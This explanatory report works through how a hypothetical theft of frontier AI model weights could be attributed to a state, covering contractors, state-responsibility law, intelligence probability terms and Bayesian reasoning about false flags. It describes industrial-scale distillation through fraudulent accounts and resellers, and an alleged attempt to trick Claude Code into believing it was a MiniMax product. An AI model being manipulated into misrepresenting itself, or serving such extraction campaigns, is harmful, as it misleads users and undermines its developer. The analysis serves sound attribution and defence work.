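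A year later, in March 2025, the US Justice Department charged eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. Prosecutors alleged that i-Soon had worked with at least 43 bureaux of that ministry and the Ministry of State Security, in at least 31 provinces and municipalities. The company charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Officials requested some of the intrusions, while i-Soon's staff carried out others on their own initiative and then tried to sell what they had found.

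These practices make it much harder to link a contractor's theft to a state. Even with proof that i-Soon had stolen a file, investigators would have to consider 43 possible clients and whether anyone had ordered the theft. On the same day, prosecutors unsealed charges against two other Chinese hackers, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, alleging that they sold stolen data to various customers, only some of whom had connections to the Chinese government and military. A frontier model would be an obvious target for hackers working without an order, since they could expect several buyers.

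Agencies from 13 countries also named companies in their August 2025 advisory on Salt Typhoon, a group that had broken into telephone companies around the world. They called the hackers Chinese state-sponsored and linked them to Sichuan Juxinhe, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie. They said these companies supplied cyber products and services to China's intelligence services, including several units of the People's Liberation Army and the Ministry of State Security. The agencies did not publish an order for any particular intrusion.

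The choice of victims made up for some of this. Call records from dozens of telephone companies are useful to an intelligence service that wants to track people, and few private buyers could do much with them. Private companies also want model weights, so the choice of target would not help link their theft to a state in the same way.

Subcontracting can put another company between the thief and the government. NSA (2026) describes QTFY, the contractor group whose domains the Justice Department seized that August, as active in freelance hacker networks and in contracting and subcontracting marketplaces, where it had traded malware and exploits. If a ministry hired one company and that company passed the job to grebe, he might not know who the client was, in which case investigators would not find out by capturing him.

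### Healey's spectrum of state responsibility

Governments and journalists often call hackers "state-backed" without explaining what the state did. In *Beyond Attribution* (2012), Jason Healey, then at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, proposed a more exact vocabulary, a "spectrum of state responsibility" with ten categories. He argued that policymakers often need to know which country is to blame more than they need to know who was at the keyboard.

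| Category | What the government does | How the Corvane theft might look |
|---|---|---|
| State-prohibited | Helps to stop the attack | Police raid the firm when the Dutch ask |
| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Cooperates but cannot stop it | Police want to help but cannot find the servers |
| State-ignored | Knows and refuses to act | The ministry hears of the copying on the second night and does nothing |
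| State-encouraged | Encourages such attacks as a policy | Officials praise people who bring home foreign AI |
| State-shaped | Gives some support to attackers who run the operation themselves | The ministry supplies hacking tools, and the firm picks Corvane |
| State-coordinated | Coordinates the attackers, for example by suggesting details | An officer mentions that Corvane will be short-staffed that week |
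| State-ordered | Directs others to attack on its behalf | The ministry commissions the theft |
| State-rogue-conducted | Loses control of some of its own cyber forces, who attack | Ministry officers steal the weights to sell them |
| State-executed | Attacks with forces under its direct control | Ministry officers steal the weights on orders |
| State-integrated | Attacks with its own forces and outsiders together | Officers break in, and the firm moves the file |

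The spectrum helps show what a piece of evidence proves. A ministry's hacking tool on Corvane's servers supports "state-shaped" but does not settle whether a higher category applies. An intercepted call in which an officer discusses the copying shows that the officer knew about it. That knowledge is compatible with almost every category, including the first if the officer was calling to have the copying stopped.

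Healey's categories apply to individual operations, so a contractor can move between them from job to job. According to prosecutors, the state ordered some of i-Soon's intrusions, while i-Soon carried out others first and then tried to sell the stolen data. The latter fit "state-encouraged" better, since a government that keeps buying stolen data gives contractors a reason to steal more. But the bureaux may have bought the data case by case, without any policy of encouragement, and it would take evidence from inside the government to know whether such a policy existed.

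Healey wanted governments to answer for attacks that they ignored or encouraged, as well as those they ordered. This makes it harder for a state to avoid blame by using a contractor. But a victim could then blame a government without showing that any official took part, and a government with poor police could look much like one that chose not to act. International law requires a closer link between the government and the attack.

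### The legal tests

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out general rules for when an act counts as a state's in its Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles aren't a treaty, but international courts rely on them, and many governments accept their rules on attribution as binding custom. A theft attributed to a state under these rules may still not have broken international law, since states have long tolerated much of one another's spying.

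The *Tallinn Manual* applies the rules to cyber operations. A group of international lawyers wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, and the second edition appeared in 2017. It represents the lawyers' own views and binds no government. Four of the Commission's articles matter most for the Corvane theft.

**Article 4** covers the organs of a state, such as its ministries, police and army. If grebe is a ministry officer, the theft is the state's act, however junior he is. Under Article 7, this holds even if he exceeded his orders, provided he was acting in his official capacity. The state probably wouldn't be responsible if he stole the weights on his day off to pay his debts, using nothing his job gave him.

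Grebe's firm is a private company. A court could still treat it as a state organ if it depended completely on the state and had no real autonomy, but the International Court of Justice applies that test very strictly, and a firm with private clients would be unlikely to meet it.

**Article 5** covers bodies that aren't state organs but that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security company that runs a prison. The *Tallinn Manual* gives the example of a private corporation that a government has authorised to conduct offensive operations against another state. An ordinary purchase contract between the ministry and grebe's firm would not be enough. If a law or a licence under it authorised the firm to collect foreign intelligence, a theft in that role would be the state's act, even without a specific order, but a theft for one of the firm's private clients would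 not.

Article 8 is most likely to decide the case. It makes the state responsible for what people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. A message from the ministry telling the firm to get Corvane's weights would be an instruction, so the theft would be the state's act. Attribution is harder when the ministry has helped the firm in general but nobody can find an order.

The leading precedent is *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that American help with their funding, training, equipment, choice of targets and planning did not by itself make the United States responsible for their violations of the laws of war, even if that help was decisive. Nicaragua needed to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the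 operations in which those violations took place. The court did hold the United States responsible for laying mines in Nicaraguan harbours, because the United States paid the people who laid them and they acted on instructions from American agents.

The *Tallinn Manual* uses the same test. Its experts took effective control of a cyber operation to include the ability to have parts of it carried out and to order a stop to those under way. Suppose the ministry pays the firm a retainer, supplies its tools and circulates a list of technologies it would like, with frontier models at the top. The firm then chooses Corvane as its target and carries out the theft. Under the reasoning in *Nicaragua*, the theft is probably not the state's act. But if a ministry officer called off the copying on the second night for fear that Corvane had noticed, and the firm resumed only when he agreed, the ministry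 would have controlled that operation.

In 1999 the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal departed from this test in the case of Duško Tadić, holding that "overall control" was enough for an organised military group. The International Court of Justice rejected that view in 2007 for questions of state responsibility. Critics of effective control object that it rewards governments for supervising their contractors loosely. Its defenders reply that a looser test would hold a state responsible for thefts that it neither chose nor could stop, and might lead a victim to retaliate against the wrong party. Even the tribunal's looser test would not clearly help Corvane's government, since grebe's firm is not a military group.

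**Article 11** applies when a state acknowledges someone else's conduct and adopts it as its own. In 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and Iran's leaders then approved the occupation and decided to prolong it. The International Court of Justice held that this had turned the occupation into an act of the state. If a minister in grebe's country announced that the nation had captured Corvane's model and would keep it, Article 11 could apply. Praising grebe as a patriot would probably not be enough. A secret purchase of the file is harder to classify, because the ministry would benefit from the theft without acknowledging it. I-Soon's alleged sales suggest that such a purchase is realistic.

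On Healey's spectrum, the state would usually be legally responsible for thefts in the last four categories, from "state-ordered" to "state-integrated". A "state-coordinated" theft is borderline and depends on whether the officer's suggestions amounted to direction. In the other categories, the theft remains the firm's own act.

A government that knows of a theft and does nothing may still breach a separate duty of due diligence. The *Tallinn Manual* includes this duty, which forbids states to knowingly let their territory be used for operations that violate other states' rights and do them serious harm. Governments disagree about whether it is binding in cyberspace. Even if it is, the ministry would be responsible for failing to stop grebe, and the theft would still be his firm's act.

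### The distillation advisory of September 2026

The closest precedent in AI concerns distillation, not weight theft. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". A White House memo from April, quoted by Lawfare, was vaguer and blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China".

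The agencies listed the American models that each company had targeted and the skills it wanted to copy. They also described how the companies used "transfer stations", resellers that hide where a request comes from, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. MiniMax had allegedly tried to trick Claude Code into believing that it was a MiniMax product. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

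Some details in the agencies' account are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, while the agencies themselves date R1's release to early 2025. Later versions of V3 might explain why some of the models are listed, but not the dates. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These errors don't undermine the main charge against the companies, but they matter for claims that readers have to take on trust.

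SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the Chinese government directed or coordinated the distillation, and offered the government's knowledge of it as an inference. The agencies may have had intercepted messages that they could not publish. They may also have reasoned that the government could hardly have overlooked a practice so widespread among the country's leading AI companies.

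Showing awareness in the later part of the period takes little secret evidence. Anthropic publicly accused three of the companies in February 2026, and the White House issued its memo in April. China's foreign ministry responded to the White House, so by then officials in Beijing at least knew of the allegations. That doesn't show that they knew the allegations were true, or that they knew anything in late 2024, when the agencies say the campaigns began.

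Even if officials certainly knew what a company was doing, that would not show they directed it. They might have learned of it from the company or from a newspaper. On Healey's spectrum, awareness combined with a refusal to act is "state-ignored". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* described the practice as tacitly encouraged but not directed by leaders in Beijing, which would make it "state-encouraged". In their own summary, the agencies claimed only awareness. Neither category would make the distillation China's act under Article 8.

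A government's power to demand a company's help is not evidence that it used that power on a particular occasion. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work, and people often argue that a Chinese company can't really refuse its government. But a company competing for customers has its own reasons to copy a better model. Evidence that a state benefited doesn't show that it directed the theft either, because a state can benefit from something it never asked for. This applies to the NSA's warning, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, that advances in Chinese models strengthen China's military and its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

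A company's general ties to the military also don't prove that the military was involved in a particular act. In June the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies, and Alibaba sued to challenge the listing, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. Even if the Pentagon wins, the listing won't show that anyone in the military told Alibaba to distil Claude.

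### How far Anthropic's attributions support the advisory

Anthropic had already accused several of the same companies. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 23 February, attributed campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax "with high confidence" and reported that they had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba in a letter to two senators. Its September report on misuse, released two days after the advisory, attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers.

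| Company | American agencies, 8 September | Anthropic, February | Anthropic, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since at least late 2024 | Over 150,000 exchanges | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Over 13 million | Named, no total |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
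| Z.AI (Zhipu) | By mid-2026 | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Not named | Not named |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | Not named | Not named | Named, no total |

The two lists agree on five companies, and both could be accurate despite their differences. Anthropic's September report covers campaigns detected since February, so it could have left out StepFun because the company had stopped using Claude by then. Anthropic also sees only its own customers' requests, whereas the agencies accused the companies of distilling models from OpenAI, Google and xAI too.

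The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the agencies seem to have relied partly on Anthropic. In February, Anthropic reported that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. SecureWorld lists the same switch among the agencies' findings, so the two attributions may be based on the same logs in MiniMax's case. Anthropic's February findings did have some outside support, because in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

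In February, Anthropic disclosed more about its methods than it had for GTG-1002, the hacking group it linked to the Chinese state in 2025. It compared IP addresses, infrastructure and request metadata (the technical details that accompany a request). It traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. It also checked the timing of MiniMax's requests against the company's published product plans. This is good evidence for attributing the activity to an organisation, because a thief from elsewhere would have had to imitate particular employees.

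The September report has much larger totals but is less clear about some of the links. Anthropic wrote that MiniMax had set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. As evidence of the reseller's purpose, Anthropic noted that it offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. That may explain why someone created the service, but Anthropic didn't publish the evidence that MiniMax owned it.

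Neither publication claims that the Chinese government directed the distillation. An AI provider can see who sends requests, but a ministry's order to a company wouldn't normally appear in them. Anthropic did find government users, including one it judged likely to be affiliated with the People's Liberation Army. That person had loaded surveillance footage into what they thought was Moonshot's Kimi model, and Moonshot had passed the requests to Claude. The person was a customer of Moonshot, and the exchange doesn't suggest that the army had any say in how Moonshot trained its models.

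The June letter may be an exception. Kundu (2026) wrote in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* that Anthropic had accused the Chinese government of complicity. But the accounts of the letter in The Free Press Journal and China's state-run *Global Times* don't mention this charge, and Anthropic did not repeat it in September, so it would be unwise to count the letter as an attribution to the state.

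### What Beijing and the companies replied

China responded on 9 September, the day after the advisory. The Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in AI, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China's progress in AI came from its own technological strength. The Commerce Ministry also described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to Chen and Li's *Global Times* article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

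These answers do not address the specific allegations. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) notes that the foreign ministry did not dispute the claims about individual companies or the account of how they had routed their requests. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to AP, and no company was publicly known to have offered a rebuttal by 10 September. Alibaba had also not answered the *Global Times* when the newspaper reported on Anthropic's accusation in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

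The Commerce Ministry's defence of the companies doesn't make the distillation China's act under Article 11. The ministry defended a common industry practice and promised to protect Chinese companies, but it never acknowledged that they had done what the agencies alleged, and it did not claim their conduct as the state's own.

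## Stating how confident the finding is

In their September 2026 advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that Chinese companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". In American intelligence reports, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80%. If the agencies were using the word in that sense, they were leaving a 20 to 45% chance that the Chinese government was unaware. A government accusing another of stealing weights would have to state its confidence just as carefully, since few readers could see the evidence.

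### Words for probability

The numbers come from Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which sets rules for how American intelligence agencies write their assessments. Analysts choose from two sets of terms and should avoid mixing them.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
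| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s, learned how badly readers and writers can misunderstand each other without such a scale. In 1951 his office called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

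Governments seldom publish their confidence as a number. Britain did in February 2020, when it stated that Russia's GRU was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible for cyberattacks on the country of Georgia. The law professor Eichensehr (2020) notes that the accusing states offered no evidence, so readers could not judge whether Britain's confidence was justified.

A probability can describe what analysts know about a past event just as well as a future one, as when a doctor gives a patient a 70% chance of already having a disease. Analysts can therefore say how likely it is that state X stole the weights, even though it either did or didn't. Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* mentions a debate over whether analysts should use probability terms for attribution at all, because the event has already happened.

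### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable analysts think a claim is, and a confidence level is a rating of how well their sources and reasoning support that estimate. For example, an analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. If an analyst has only one informant's word that state X stole Corvane's weights, they might think the claim is 70% likely but have low confidence in that estimate, because the next report could easily move it to 30% or 95%.

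Under the directive, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. If an analyst writes "We have high confidence that state X very likely stole the weights," a reader could take the likelihood to be either 85% or close to certainty. The analyst should instead write that state X very likely stole the weights, then give the confidence level and the reasons for it separately.

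The two measures are still connected. In a paper written in 2019 and released under freedom of information law, the National Intelligence University (2024) describes an analyst who writes that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow and then expresses low confidence in that judgement. This makes no sense, because an analyst who distrusts the evidence that much has no grounds for near certainty.

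The directive doesn't define the confidence levels. The levels high, moderate and low come from the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the whole intelligence community. Agencies mostly adopted these three levels but disagreed about the criteria. According to the National Intelligence University, they all put the most weight on the quality of the sources, while some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was and whether someone might be deceiving them. Most reports seemed to end up with "moderate" by default. So if two agencies report moderate confidence in an attribution, an outsider can't assume they mean the same thing.

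### The 2018 guide to cyber attribution

ODNI's *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (September 2018) applied these ideas to computer intrusions. It lists tradecraft, infrastructure, malware and intent as the main indicators, and adds information from outside the government, such as security companies' reports. It distinguishes attribution to a place of origin, to a device or online identity, and to the person or organisation that directed the operation, which it describes as the hardest. Analysts should give a separate judgement for each and identify what they don't know.

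The guide defines the three confidence levels for attribution as follows:

- **High:** the evidence as a whole is beyond a reasonable doubt, and there is no reasonable alternative.
- **Moderate:** the evidence is clear and convincing, and there are only circumstantial cases for the alternatives.
- **Low:** more than half of the evidence points to one culprit, but there are significant gaps.

These definitions are easy to apply, but they blur the distinction in the directive because they mostly describe how likely the suspect is to be guilty. Companies may use "confidence" in yet another way. *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, from the security company Sophos, adapts ODNI's general scale and defines "high confidence" as sound argument, consistent reporting from several good sources, and few gaps or assumptions. If several excellent sources left two states equally likely to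 have stolen Corvane's weights, an analyst could have high confidence in those even odds under Sophos' definition, but could not have high confidence in either suspect under the guide's.

### The 2017 assessment of Russian interference

ODNI's *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017) contains the joint CIA, FBI and NSA assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. All three agencies had high confidence that President Vladimir Putin had ordered an influence campaign. They also judged that he had hoped to help Donald Trump's chances by discrediting Hillary Clinton, the CIA and FBI with high confidence and the NSA with moderate confidence.

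The disagreement was about motive. Mike Rogers, the NSA's director, later told senators that the judgement about motive didn't have the same quality or number of sources as the others. Intelligence officials had already held back from a formal assessment the previous month, partly because they did not yet have specific intelligence that Russian officials had directed the hackers to pass material to WikiLeaks, according to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*.

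A bipartisan Senate Intelligence Committee report in 2020 found the difference between the agencies reasonable. But a CIA review released in July 2025 by John Ratcliffe, the director Trump appointed, concluded that the judgement hadn't merited high confidence. Both reviews treated the disagreement as a question about the strength of the sources, which readers can't assess without access to them.

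In a weight theft, agencies could likewise agree on who copied the file but disagree about who ordered it. Suppose they are 95% sure that grebe's firm copied the weights, and think there is a 60% chance that the ministry ordered the theft if the firm did it. The probability that the firm stole the weights on the ministry's orders is then 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. An announcement that "state-linked hackers almost certainly stole the weights" would be defensible, but many readers would think the government was 95% sure the ministry ordered the theft.

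### Proof in court and between states

American prosecutors have to prove a criminal charge beyond a reasonable doubt to a unanimous jury. The law doesn't attach a percentage to that standard. Directive 203 doesn't apply to purely law-enforcement information, so an FBI agent building a criminal case doesn't have to use its probability words.

An indictment requires much less proof than a conviction. Prosecutors need only persuade a grand jury that there is probable cause, and the defence doesn't take part. Keitner's *Attribution by Indictment* counted more than a dozen American indictments since 2014 that implicated foreign states in cyberattacks, ten of them from 2018. Many of those accused live in countries that won't extradite them, so their cases may never reach a jury. An indictment of a Chinese or Russian officer is a more detailed accusation than a press statement, but usually no court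 has tested it.

Practitioners sometimes equate their own standard of proof with the legal one. Justin Harvey, who ran incident response at the consultancy Accenture, told Nextgov in *You Don't Need to Catch Hackers in the Act* (2016) that full certainty would require physical evidence of someone at the keyboard. He described his usual level of proof as basically beyond a reasonable doubt and as "a 90 percent kind of world". But 90 percent confidence leaves a one in ten chance of convicting the wrong person, which a juror might well consider a reasonable doubt.

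States have no agreed standard of proof. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), a joint study by Chinese and European legal experts for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes four that courts and scholars use. From most to least demanding, they are proof beyond reasonable doubt, clear and convincing evidence, a preponderance of the evidence, and prima facie evidence, which is enough unless the other side rebuts it. The International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence for exceptionally grave charges such as genocide, so it would probably accept less in a case of stolen weights.

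Most governments would decide how to respond to a theft without going to court. The study reports that, on the prevailing view, a state needs more proof for a harsher response. The European team holds that international law sets no specific standard of evidence in this situation, and that a state that retaliates against the wrong country may itself break the law. The Chinese team thinks there should be a minimum standard, but isn't sure anyone can define it. Davis, in *Developing Applicable Standards of Proof for Peacetime Cyber Attribution*, reads the current rules on countermeasures (otherwise unlawful acts that a victim state may take in response to a breach) as leaving no room for error. He proposes requiring a preponderance of the evidence for countermeasures and clear and convincing evidence for self-defence.

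The two teams also disagree about unlawfully obtained evidence. If Corvane's government learned of the ministry's order by breaking into the ministry's network in violation of international law, the Chinese team would not let it base a public accusation on what it found. The European team would, although the government would still have to answer for the break-in. Under the Chinese team's rule, a state could be unable to use the only evidence that shows who ordered the theft.

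Governments also disagree about whether they have to show their evidence. In 2015 a group of UN experts from countries including the United States, Russia and China agreed that accusations against states "should be substantiated", but did not say how much evidence that would take. Eichensehr reports that the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands have since denied any legal duty to publish their evidence. She adds that China and Russia, which have often been accused, would benefit from a rule forcing accusers to reveal their sources.

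### Calculating the probability that state X did it

Analysts can use Bayes' theorem to estimate how likely each suspect is to be the thief. They first give each suspect a prior, which is the probability they assign to its guilt before considering a new clue. They multiply each prior by the probability of finding the clue if that suspect were the thief, then divide each product by the sum of all the products so that the new probabilities add up to one. *ARCANE* (2026), a proposal for recognising attackers across separate campaigns, also uses this method.

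Suppose the clue in the Corvane case is an infrastructure overlap. The Rotterdam server has the same certificate as servers used by a group that analysts link to state X. If a contractor carried out the theft, it counts as the client's theft. All the numbers are invented.

| Suspect | Prior | Chance of the clue if guilty | Product | After one clue | After a second, independent clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
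| State X | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| State Y | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Criminals or a rival | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Lone insider | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.01 | Under 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.345, so the probability is 0.300 divided by 0.345, or 0.87. In the directive's terms, analysts would go from a roughly even chance to "very likely". A second, independent clue with the same likelihoods raises the probability to 0.98, or "almost certain". If the second clue only repeats the first, the probability stays at 0.87.

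If analysts give a possible culprit a prior probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. After the surprise at Hugging Face, they should reserve some probability for a culprit they haven't thought of.

### One source behind several reports

It can be hard to tell whether two reports are independent. If there is an even chance that the second report on Corvane repeats the first, the probability for X is 0.91, which is closer to the 0.87 from one report than to the 0.98 from two independent reports. Even a moderate suspicion of a shared source removes most of the benefit of a second report.

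CrowdStrike blamed China for the OPM breach in July 2015, weeks after Clapper had called China the leading suspect. Eichensehr quotes the company's co-founder, Dmitri Alperovitch, as saying that the finding relied on "indicators we received from the U.S. government" as well as CrowdStrike's own analysis. Treating the company's and the government's attributions as independent would therefore count some of the same evidence twice.

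Statements by allies can give the same false impression. In December 2017 six countries blamed North Korea for WannaCry, ransomware that disrupted British hospitals and companies around the world. Australia said it had consulted its allies as well as its own intelligence agencies, Japan expressed support for the American announcement, and New Zealand supported its partners' action. It is useful to know that six governments were willing to make the accusation publicly, but their statements don't show how many had evidence of their own. There may have been only one or two separate investigations.

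If several governments blamed state X for a weight theft, the strength of their agreement would depend on what each had seen first-hand. One might have intercepted a message while another had seized a server, which would give them separate evidence. But if they had all relied on the same report from Corvane's incident-response firm, they would share any mistakes in it.

### The prior and the chance of a false flag

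In the Corvane example, analysts would find the prior for X and the chance that someone framed X the hardest assumptions to justify. To compare their effects, we can suppose that a thief other than X might plant both clues on purpose, and that the other suspects' priors stay in the same proportion to one another as the prior for X changes.

| Prior for X | One clue, no framing | Two independent clues, no framing | Two clues, 1% chance of framing | Two clues, 10% chance of framing |
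|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The prior probability that the state is responsible matters a great deal when there is only one clue, but much less after two independent clues. Halving the prior from 0.5 to 0.25 then lowers the final probability only from 0.98 to 0.93. With the prior at 0.5, a 10% chance that the state was framed lowers the final probability to 0.77, the same as cutting the prior to about 0.07.

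This is because the two clues would hardly ever occur together by accident. If X were innocent and nobody were framing it, analysts would find both less than 1% of the time. If X were innocent but there were a 10% chance that someone was framing it, they would find both nearly 13 times as often. More clues of the same kind don't help much, because someone who can plant two can probably plant three. With a 20% chance of framing, the second clue lowers the probability that X is guilty from 0.69 to 0.64, because X would leave both traces only 36% of the time, while a forger would always leave both.

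Analysts should put more effort into finding clues that are hard to fake than into collecting more that are easy to fake. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (2024) rates control servers as highly relevant to attribution but low in integrity, meaning attackers can easily manipulate them. Nobody knows how often attackers frame someone else, so analysts should estimate their confidence using several assumed rates.

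*ARCANE* gives older evidence less weight because groups change their tools and servers. This makes sense when the main worry is that a server has changed hands, but it can be a mistake when the main worry is forgery. Investigators traced Olympic Destroyer to the GRU, despite its planted clues, through infrastructure that was two years old.

### When China is the default suspect

American officials investigating the theft of frontier weights would probably suspect China first. Base rates (how often each suspect has done similar things before) are a reasonable place to start. China has a long record of stealing commercial technology, some of it proved in court, as in the case of Xu Yanjun, the intelligence officer who tried to recruit the GE Aviation engineer. It also has AI developers that could run a stolen model. Giving every suspect the same prior would ignore this evidence.

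*ARCANE* starts with equal priors, which look neutral but depend on how analysts divide up the suspects. With the four suspects in the Corvane example, X would start at 0.25 and reach 0.71 after the first clue. If analysts listed criminals and rival developers separately, X would start at 0.2 and reach only 0.63 on the same evidence.

A base rate is sound if the past cases resemble the present one and investigators solved them without assuming the answer. Both conditions are hard to meet for weight theft. No state has been confirmed to have stolen frontier weights, so analysts have to use other kinds of cases, and thefts of trade secrets are probably a better substitute than cyberattacks in general. The distillation cases show that Chinese companies want the abilities of American models, but they are of limited help because a company that can copy those abilities through ordinary-looking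 accounts has less need to steal the weights.

The argument becomes circular when analysts base the prior on past attributions that were themselves decided by the prior. Suppose X commits half of 100 thefts. In 40 of them, investigators find evidence that would have identified any thief, and 20 of those turn out to be X's work. In the other 60 they find nothing useful and blame X because it is the most probable suspect. Investigators have now attributed 80 thefts to X. An analyst who takes 0.8 as the prior for the next case will reach 0.96 after the first clue, when the right answer is 0.87. If that case is also attributed to X, the prior rises again.

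The solution is to count only the cases in which investigators had direct evidence, such as an intercepted order, a confession or a seized computer, and to treat the others as unsolved. Even then, the records depend on who makes the accusations. The indictments Keitner examines implicate four states, China, Iran, Russia and North Korea, and Eichensehr finds that private companies mostly name the same four. Most of the companies that attribute attacks publicly are American, and a count by a Chinese security company would look different. Private researchers have also named Lebanon, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Kaspersky has described tools widely understood to be the NSA's without naming the United States.

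*Honing Cyber Attribution* (Canfil, 2016) argues that governments are likely to be behind attacks by non-state hackers in fewer circumstances than people usually assume. If so, many analysts start with too high a prior for every state and too low a prior for criminals or rivals acting on their own.

Analysts can also count the same evidence twice within one investigation. If they set the prior for state X at 0.5 because X badly wants frontier AI, they can't later count X's motive as new evidence. A state that people already suspect is also the obvious one to frame, because people will believe the accusation. Analysts who raise the prior for China should therefore usually raise the probability of a false flag as well.

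### Whether the probabilities are any good

Analysts are well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely turn out to be true about 80% of the time. Researchers can check this for forecasts by comparing them with what later happens. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) did this for 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. The analysts were well calibrated and, if anything, too cautious, since the events they considered likely to happen did so more often than they had estimated.

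Nobody appears to have published a comparable test for attributions. An election forecast can be checked against the result, but a state accused of hacking usually denies it, and the truth may never come out. The cases that do get resolved are few, and they are an unusual sample for the same reasons that the timed cases are. Suppose an analyst has made 20 attributions at 87% and the truth about all of them later emerges. Even a perfectly calibrated analyst would have about a one in nine chance of getting 15 or fewer right, so a score of 15 wouldn't show that she was overconfident.

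Intelligence agencies could get more data by testing analysts on staged intrusions, where the organisers know who did it and have planted some of the clues. The agencies would also need analysts to state their confidence as numbers, which analysts have resisted. An article on the CIA's website recounts how the Defense Intelligence Agency tried putting percentages in two of its main report series in 1976 and later dropped the experiment. With the directive's terms, a tester can only check that claims called "very likely" turn out to be true 80 to 95% of the time, so an analyst who is right 81% of the time would pass as easily as one who is right 94% of the time.

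## Acting and speaking before and after a state is named

Corvane's government has to make some decisions before it can be sure who took the weights. If officials wait a month to establish whether a ministry was involved, the thief has that month to copy the file and pass it on, and other developers go unwarned. Officials therefore have to work out which responses a probability of 60% or 87% would justify.

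### How sure a government needs to be

Let p be the probability that state X stole the weights. If the government responds and X is innocent, it pays a cost C. If the government holds back and X is guilty, it pays a cost B. On average, responding costs (1 − p) × C and holding back costs p × B. The government should therefore respond when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + B).

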